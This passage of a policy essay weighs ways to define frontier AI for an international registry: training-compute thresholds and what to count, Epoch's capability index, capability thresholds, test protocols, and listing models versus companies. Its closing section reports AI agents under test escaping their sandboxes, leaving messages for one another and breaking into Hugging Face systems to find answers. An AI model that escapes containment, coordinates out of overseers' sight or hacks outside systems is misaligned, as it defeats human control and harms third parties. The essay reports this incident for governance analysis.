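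Epoch illustrates this with approximate costs. A developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and reach the same overall performance. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models gradually, and thought it unlikely to make up for orders of magnitude less pre-training. A tenfold saving is one order of magnitude, so their forecast now looks too cautious, at least for tasks such as coding. They also warned that pre-training might become less important, which would make compute a worse guide to risk.

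Whether models like GPT-5 cross the threshold matters more to a registry than whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Belfield estimated, most of these models used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have left them out. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have included any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4.

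Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

Epoch expected developers to learn how to use post-training on larger models, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. This is hard to check because there seem to be no public estimates of training compute for GPT-6 or the other closed frontier models of 2026, and estimates for earlier closed models are uncertain. A registry that asked developers for their models' training compute would fill this gap.

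### What to include in the total

Governments would also need a common way of counting training compute, as the earlier fine-tuning example showed. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, points to the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs. The EU guidelines are a useful starting point because they deal with most of the hard cases.

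#### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. Measuring compute again for every adapted version would have been a lot of work for very little extra accuracy.

That advice is out of date. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. Epoch doubts that such growth can last much more than a year. Even so, a rule that excluded this compute could already miss a large part of the total.

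As a general rule, the European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning. They can leave out compute used for training a separate model that scores the main model's attempts, for safety tests, and for experiments that only taught staff something. This last exclusion is large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. If experiments are included, GPT-5 may well have taken more compute than GPT-4.5.

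#### Synthetic data and distillation

Suppose a developer uses a large "teacher" model to generate training text for a smaller "student". The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It generates 20 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 2 trillion. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so all 20 trillion take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's own training takes 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

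| What the rule includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Its own training only | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also writing the text that the developer kept | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also writing the text that the developer discarded | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also training the teacher | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The student is below the EU threshold in the first two rows and above it in the last two. The third row applies under the guidelines, which count the compute used to generate discarded text but not the compute used to train the teacher. However, if the text is publicly accessible, the guidelines allow developers to leave out the compute that produced it, because such text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The first row would then apply, and the same model would fall below the threshold.

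Counting the teacher's training would reflect where many of the student's abilities came from, but it could also fill a registry with tiny models. A tiny phone model trained with this teacher would have a total above 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If another company made the teacher, the student's developer may also not know how much compute its training used. A registry could instead ask for the teacher's name in a separate field and leave the teacher's compute out of the total.

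#### Merged models

Developers can merge two trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The European Commission counts the compute used to train both models towards the merged model's total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore produce a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although both originals were below it.

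The annex doesn't specify how to count compute when both merged models came from the same original. If a developer made two versions of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spent 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning each and then merged them, the total would be 8 × 10²⁴ if the original counted once and 1.4 × 10²⁵ if it counted twice. Counting it once seems fairer, since the developer trained it only once, but a shared rule should specify this.

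#### Computation when the model is used

A model also uses compute each time it answers, a stage engineers call *inference*. A user can get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try many times and choosing the best attempt. Hooker cites research from 2023 that found various techniques applied after pre-training, some of them during inference, gave improvements equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

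*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the use of training compute thresholds. A model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it if somebody used enough compute to run it. This effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But governments can't easily add inference compute to the threshold, because the total would then depend on how people used the model, and the same model might count as frontier AI in a well-funded laboratory but not on a student's laptop.

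A registry has to decide whether to include a model before most of the model's use takes place, so inference compute doesn't work well as a criterion for registration. Developers could still report in the model's entry how much compute they allowed it during testing, so that officials would know whether its scores came from quick answers or from thousands of attempts.

#### Closing the gaps

Developers could use several of these techniques to stay below a threshold deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models, the expansion of small models into larger ones and heavier use of inference. Each can give a developer a more capable model while using less of the compute that counts towards a threshold. The paper recommends keeping compute thresholds but adjusting the count when a developer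 has used such a technique.

These adjustments would make the rule fairer but harder to apply. They rest on experiments that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, were not designed to measure these savings, and they depend on developers disclosing how they made their models. Compute is appealing largely because two people with the same records will get the same answer, and each adjustment based on a disputed estimate makes that less likely. A registry could probably do without most of the adjustments if it recorded the techniques and allowed officials to ask about models just below the threshold.

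### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold a year, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years.

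| Time since the ability took 10²⁶ FLOP | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Both rates are uncertain, and the true rate could be outside this range. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that only a few papers had tried to measure efficiency gains, and that researchers didn't agree on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it. The rate may also differ between tasks such as coding and translation. Efficiency can also improve unevenly, as the sudden gain from reasoning methods suggests.

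One possible solution is *effective compute*, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in methods. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train but would have taken 10²⁶ to reach the same performance with the methods of two years earlier, its effective compute relative to those methods is 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. A developer can't calculate it reliably before training, and the result depends on which performance test the developer chooses.

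Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but there are also reasons to raise it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a typical large run would become ten times larger in about 1.7 years. The amount of computation per dollar from machine learning chips also doubled every 2.1 years, so more companies could afford a run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow faster each year.

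Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the registry's purpose. Suppose a frontier model that can find serious software flaws took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Two years later, at the slower rate of improvement, another developer could train an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The newer model would be just as useful to a hacker, but it would not be among the most capable of its time. Governments would need to lower the threshold to track every model with that ability. If they only want to list the current frontier, they need to raise it as the largest training runs grow, while watching for models like GPT-5 that perform better with less compute.

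Heim and Koessler read the EU's law as aiming at the current frontier, because it compares models with "the most advanced" ones without fixing a date. On that reading, the Commission should be raising its threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

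## Could a registry define the frontier by what models can do?

A registry could use capability as its entry rule, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" than training compute is. But someone would have to test a model to know whether it belongs on the list, and two competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

Governments could write such a rule in two ways. A *relative rule* compares a model with the best models of its time. An *absolute rule* covers any model that can do a specified thing, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, however many other models can do it too. Only the absolute category keeps growing, as with the two readings of the Bletchley wording. An absolute rule set at the general ability of GPT-4 in March 2023 would now cover GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. GPT-5 nano scores 141 on an index from Epoch AI,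 while GPT-4 scores 126.

### Comparing models with the best

The EU's phrase "the most advanced" is a relative test, with no set margin by which a model must lead. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies' membership fees, uses time as the margin. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wrote this definition to decide which companies can join, and deliberately made it wider than the current state of the art.

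*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to propose which developers outside experts should audit. The definition covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The paper treats the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's rule. A company that built an outstanding AI agent on another developer's model could count under this definition but not under the Forum's.

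The two definitions also differ in ways that would matter to a registry. Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks, whereas a general-purpose model with modest overall scores might meet the Forum's definition because of its hacking ability. The Forum compares models only with those that have been widely deployed, so its 12-month period presumably doesn't start when a developer gives a model to a few selected partners, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos.

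A list of only the best models would change often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. A list of all models no more than 12 months behind the best would be steadier, and it would usually include more than one country. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The list would therefore include the best Chinese models at the average gap but no Chinese models at the widest.

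### Applying the Forum's rule

The Forum doesn't say which measure of performance to use. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Its basic formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. If α(C − D) is 2, it scores 88 per cent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models link those benchmarks. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score on this scale.

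*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but uses one for simplicity. This has some justification, because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields.

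We calculate the Forum's bar on a given day as the highest score among models released at least a year earlier. This treats release as wide deployment, which is generous for models that few people could use at first. The next table gives the bar in three editions of the index, based on Epoch AI's data on models up to December 2025, its data up to June 2026, and its data as of 1 September 2026.

| Bar rises on | Model that sets it | December 2025 edition | June 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
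|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.5 | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Not listed | 154.7 | 155.1 |

In the June edition, the bar is 150.5 from 7 October and rises to 153.4 on 18 November because Gemini 3 Pro turns one year old that day. A model that scores 152 is therefore frontier AI on 17 November but not on 18 November, even though the model itself has not changed.

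Based on the September figures, nine models from seven developers leave the category on 18 November, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Meta's Muse Spark. One of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only five months old. So the Forum's 12-month rule doesn't guarantee a model 12 months on the list. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that matches the best score on release stays on the list for about a year, and one that starts 7 points behind stays for about six months.

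The range of scores that counts as frontier also depends on the pace of progress. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year, so a 12-month window would have covered only models within about 6 points of the best. Brundage and colleagues point out that if general scores rose more slowly, very few systems would meet their definition.

#### How exact is the bar?

The index isn't precise enough for such a sharp cutoff. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 150.2 to 154.0, and its interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1. The intervals overlap so much that it's uncertain which model ranks higher.

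A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch re-estimates all scores as new results arrive. In the June edition, Muse Spark scores 154.6, above the bar for 18 November, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max falls short with 153.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses by 0.02 points. In the September edition, Muse Spark drops to 152.6 and misses the bar, while Qwen3.7-Max rises to 153.6 and clears it. A developer could reasonably object to gaining or losing legal duties in this way.

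One practical advantage of the index over the EU's wording is that anyone can predict most rises in the bar, because it comes from models that are already a year old. On the September figures, the bar will reach about 162.5 on 9 June 2027, a year after the release of Claude Fable 5. Developers would know roughly what score they had to beat, but they couldn't be sure of their own model's score until they had trained and tested it.

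A registry would also need to decide who runs the index. Google DeepMind funded the *Rosetta Stone* paper and some Google DeepMind researchers worked on it, and a Google model sets the threshold on 18 November. Epoch describes the index as its own independent product and publishes the code, so an international body could run its own version. It probably should, given how much the experts in the OECD survey worried about conflicts of interest.

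#### Should the entry lapse?

A registry has reason to remove a model once it falls below the bar. Otherwise, the developer would keep filing updates about a product it no longer cares about, and a count of entries would overstate the number of current frontier models.

But a model doesn't become less dangerous when it leaves the frontier. Epoch lists GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so copies will remain in circulation whatever the registry does. If someone found a dangerous flaw in it, officials would still want to know what the model was and whom to contact.

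I think the entry should stay and its status should change. The entry could show the dates when the model was frontier AI, and the registry could count only models that currently have that status. Developers would keep their contact details up to date but stop filing other information. To reduce disputes, a model could keep its status until its whole interval was below the bar. GLM-5.2 would then keep its status past 18 November, because the top of its interval is 154.0, and lose it on 11 December, when the bar rises to 155.1.

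### Asking whether a model can do something dangerous

Governments may care less about a model's rank than about whether it could help someone attack a power grid. An absolute rule addresses this concern directly, usually by setting a *capability threshold*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer needs additional safety measures.

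They compare it with compute thresholds, which they too would use only as a first filter, and with risk thresholds. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For instance, a model must not add more than a few percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Harm is what governments ultimately want to control, but the OECD survey recorded doubts about estimating it. Capability is easier to test but one step further from harm, which also depends on how many malicious people can use the model and how well society has prepared.

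Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Governments or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, and then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm. This helps them set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high.

Some invented numbers show how this could work for biological weapons. Suppose 200 groups a year would try to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.002 a year. If governments accept an increase of 0.01 a year, the total can be at most 0.012, or a chance of 6 in 100,000 for each group. A model would then reach the capability threshold if it made such a group six times as likely to succeed. Testers would still need an experiment that could detect a sixfold increase, and every number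 in the calculation is a guess.

#### Company thresholds

Companies have mostly described their thresholds in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level for biology, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework's "Critical" level for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. Anthropic has a separate threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

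These thresholds describe different capabilities. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen might not help an expert make a new one. A registry that accepted each company's own label would have much the same problem as one that merged national lists, and the companies would also be judging their own models.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to measure any increase in risk against a base case. If the base case includes every AI model already available, the first model that can help a novice crosses the threshold, but a second, equally capable model adds little and may not. The absolute rule has then become relative to earlier models. OpenAI's framework avoided this by comparing its models with the tools available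 in 2021.

An absolute rule would also include a small model with one dangerous skill, like Developer C's in the earlier example, and leave out a highly capable general model that showed none of the dangerous skills tested for. The resulting list may be more useful, but "frontier AI" would be a poor name for it.

### Who would have to take the test?

If developers have to register only models that test results show to have dangerous abilities, it remains unclear whether a developer must test its model in the first place. A company that never tests for these abilities can truthfully say that it knows of none. Testing every model would solve this, but developers release so many that it would be far too expensive.

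The usual approach is to use a compute threshold to determine which developers must test their models, as Heim and Koessler propose. A registry would then use the test results to decide whether a model counted as frontier AI.

The filter would have to be lower than the thresholds in current laws. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little over half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Yet the model met the Forum's definition, on the September scores, from its release in January 2026 until August, when GPT-5 raised the score needed. A filter of 10²⁴ FLOP would have included Kimi K2.5, but also many models far from the frontier.

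Testers would be scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff. With a low filter, most developers would probably have to run a short, automated set of tests themselves, and outside experts would examine only the models that came close to a threshold.

### Tests that are too easy or wrong

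A benchmark stops being useful when most new models score close to 100 per cent, which researchers call *saturation*. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. The formula for the index shows why scores near 100 per cent barely distinguish between models. When α(C − D) rises from 4 to 5, the expected score only goes from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, whereas a rise from 0 to 1 takes it from 50 to 73 per cent.

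Benchmark scores can rise quickly, as they did on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set. Epoch made the corrections because 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems had errors.

Saturation mostly harms relative rules, because officials can no longer tell which model is better. Errors in a test can do more damage to absolute rules. Suppose a model has to register if it completes 90 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but the scoring program wrongly rejects correct solutions to 15 per cent of them. A model that solved every task would score 85 per cent, so it would not have to register.

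Combining several tests reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, and there are two ways to do it. The first is to average the scores, as the ECI does. Epoch can also add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate. But Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field, so an average would probably miss Developer C. Developers can also train their models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

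The second way is to let a developer qualify by meeting any one of several thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a threshold for general capability alongside others for specific risks. Epoch already calculates a separate index for hacking, and a model can get a score on it even with too few results for the general index. Developer C could qualify through the hacking index.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a registry used five tests, each of which wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless models, and the errors were unrelated, about 23 per cent of harmless models would be flagged at least once. Since an unnecessary registration is such a small burden, officials could accept this and exempt models that were obviously flagged by mistake.

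### The software around the model

Even a sound test can give two very different scores for one model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the information available to it as it works). A registry with a threshold of 80 per cent would have covered Astra only under the second setup.

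ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model handles new problems, not whether it can do anything dangerous, but the same difficulty applies to hacking tests. A developer has an incentive to advertise the higher score and report the lower one to the registry. The correct score can also change after release if someone else writes better software for the model, even if the developer has done nothing.

Relative and absolute rules need different test setups. For a relative rule, every model should run in the same software, since otherwise the scores partly reflect the programmers' skill. The Foundation likewise treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure. For an absolute rule, the higher figure is more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Testers can't try every possible setup, so they should allow for the possibility that a better one would produce a higher score. Raman and colleagues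 recommend safety margins for this kind of uncertainty. If a model is thought to become dangerous at 80 per cent, the registry might ask developers to report at 60.

### Secret tests and a shared protocol

Governments can't apply a test that they haven't seen, so the classified American benchmark can't serve as an international standard. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But publishing every question would spoil the test, because developers could train on the answers, and questions about biological weapons might be dangerous to publish.

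A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and keep the tasks private. The agreed protocol would have to fix at least:

- the software and tools that the model may use;
- the number of attempts and the amount of computation for each task;
- whether the testers switch off the model's safeguards;
- how they score the answers and correct mistakes in the test;
- who runs the test and who may check the results.

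Brundage and colleagues describe a network of government AI institutes, formed in 2024, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. In July 2025, nine members, not including the United States, announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. The institutes could hold the private tasks and run them for countries without their own testers.

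China is not a member, and this may be the biggest obstacle to a capability rule for a worldwide registry. Brundage and colleagues know of no Chinese system that outsiders have tested before release. Data laws and export controls on both sides can keep foreign testers out, and governments may not want to let them in. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run the protocol. For a closed model, the registry would have to accept a result from the developer's own country or leave the field blank.

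## Should the registry list models, systems or companies, and from what moment?

The registry would probably work best if each developer registered its frontier models separately and described the main systems that use each one. Entries would have to begin before release, because the model mainly responsible for a break-in at an outside company in July 2026 was one that OpenAI never planned to release. Governments need to agree on these points together with the threshold, because two countries with the same threshold will report different totals if one counts models and the other counts companies.

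### How many entries?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A registry of models would list them as one entry, a registry of systems would list them as two, and a registry of companies would list Anthropic.

OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Astra with different levels of restriction, but under a single name. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying customers were to get the model within days of its launch, while its strongest hacking capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. That is again one model, at least two systems and one company. An official counting by product name would find two frontier models at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, although the two companies had done much the same thing.

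In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document, covers both, so a registry that took its entries from such documents would have one entry for two models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI as putting Astra, but not Sol, at its "High" level for AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI), an important difference that a shared entry could easily blur.

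The numbers grow much faster with open-weight models. Suppose Z.ai runs one chatbot on its open-weight model GLM-5.2, and 50 other companies each fine-tune a copy for their own product. That makes 51 systems. If the fine-tuned copies count as separate models, there are also 51 models from 51 companies. Otherwise, there is one model from one company.

| Case | Models | Systems | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
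| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | At least 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 2 | At least 2 | 1 (OpenAI again) |
| GLM-5.2 with 50 adapted copies | 1 or 51 | 51 | 1 or 51 |
| Total | 5 or 55 | At least 57 | 3 or 53 |

In the system figures, each model with its own set of safeguards counts as one system. If ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex count separately, GPT-6.2 alone accounts for four systems.

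A list of systems would come closest to what people use, but it would soon have thousands of entries, and developers constantly change the software and safeguards around a model. A list of models would be more manageable, but an entry describing only the trained network would not show the difference between Fable and Mythos. Adding a field for each level of access, with the safeguards that apply and the kind of customer who gets it, would mostly solve this.

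### The case for listing companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models, through an *entity-based rule* triggered by features of the company. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper presents both the amount and the type of spending as illustrations.

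They argue, in part, that companies change more slowly than models. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and think legislators can follow those firms' spending more easily than their training methods. In September 2024, for instance, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a typical compute threshold would have missed it, but a list of companies would still have included OpenAI.

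Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A developer could let a foreign state steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could run a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology alongside a weaker model that has it, and the two together could pose a risk that neither poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Once a medicine has left the factory, by contrast, the manufacturer's actions rarely make it more dangerous.

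Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm without reaching customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors, so the paper isn't independent support. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the US executive branch is considering a company-based design in which a self-regulatory body's rules would bind all frontier AI developers.

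These are good reasons to regulate companies but weaker reasons for a registry to list only companies, because OpenAI would be one entry whether it had one frontier model or ten.

### California's comparison

Governor Newsom's expert group was more sceptical of company thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report compares four kinds of feature that a threshold could measure, each with a precedent from another field.

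| Feature of the | Example for AI | Precedent | First known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees can skip some injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute | Some US plants need a permit if they emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development |
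| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The last column matters for a registry because a developer can't register before training on the basis of a test score it will get months later. Bommasani and colleagues also ask how easy each quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They mention an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied. A spending threshold could have the same problem if only the company knows what it spends.

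They advise choosing the measure that fits the purpose, and they find generic company thresholds "generally undesirable" for now. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by headcount, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model. A huge company in another industry could exceed the threshold while only trying out AI. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use training compute only as a first filter. They see promise in test results and user numbers, although testers still disagree about which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

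Bommasani and colleagues disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than they appear to. They warn about customary measures, such as headcount, that take no account of how the AI industry works. Spending on general-purpose AI research is much more specific to that industry, since a supermarket chain with 300,000 employees would spend almost nothing on it.

### Companies on the wrong side of the line

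A spending rule would still misclassify some firms, such as one that spends $2 billion on general-purpose models but never produces one near the best. Listing such a firm might suit a regulator worried about stolen training methods, but it would inflate a count of frontier developers.

Missing a small firm with a frontier model would be worse. A spending rule is better at catching such firms than a revenue rule like California's, since a start-up with no sales can spend $1 billion of its investors' money. Neither rule would catch a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. Their case for company rules also assumes that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so it weakens if a small firm can match those systems for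 less.

A large developer might also split its spending among affiliates so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for example by treating banks under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This is convincing within one country. But if two affiliates in different countries each spent $600 million, each could look too small to the authority that supervises it. An international registry would need the total spending of the whole corporate group.

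Joint ventures are harder because the partners may not be under common control. If two independent companies each put $700 million into a shared model and spend nothing else on AI, neither reaches $1 billion, although the project costs $1.4 billion. The rule could attribute the full cost to both partners and require them to choose which one files.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, in which a law covers any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or at least $100 million of compute. They see it as a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back some problems of model thresholds. For a registry, the hybrid seems better than a test based only on models or only on companies, because it leaves out firms that have no model above the threshold but still covers small firms that do.

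### When is a model new?

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a major weakness in model-based rules, which is that someone has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage models, so a rule that covered every small change would be unworkable, while a looser one could miss a change that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. The company would also have to report between those dates if it made a major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk.

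Regular reports would suit a registry well, but counting models still requires a rule for what makes one model separate from another. If every company set its own rule, one might report five versions as a single model while another listed each version separately.

Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a release needs a new registry entry. "GPT-6.2 Astra" sounds like a small update to GPT-6 Astra. But when OpenAI tested both on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got the target to run code of the model's choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). Even the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol managed 50.5 per cent. Astra's relative gain is about 70 per cent, far above the 20 per cent at which McKernon and colleagues would require a full new entry. If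 the update had improved only the model's work with spreadsheets, a line in the existing entry would have been enough.

A developer that changes the safeguards on a registered model should update the access fields in the existing entry, not create a new one. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's default limits on high-risk hacking requests, and a change like this to a registered model may leave the trained network exactly the same.

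Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments may want different duties for a model's original developer and for anyone who modifies it. A registry could use the EU's one-third rule to decide when the modifier has to file, and link the new entry to the original model's entry. It would also need to require filings from companies that remove safeguards, even below the one-third threshold, because removing them takes very little compute. Anonymous people who post altered copies online would probably ignore the rule.

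### What a release-based registry would have missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks, some of which may have no known solution. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way onto the internet, left each other messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for answers.

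OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model it calls Internal Model 1. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not intended to release it. OpenAI began training it and several other research models in May and June. In mid-May an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs like these and failed to act on them.

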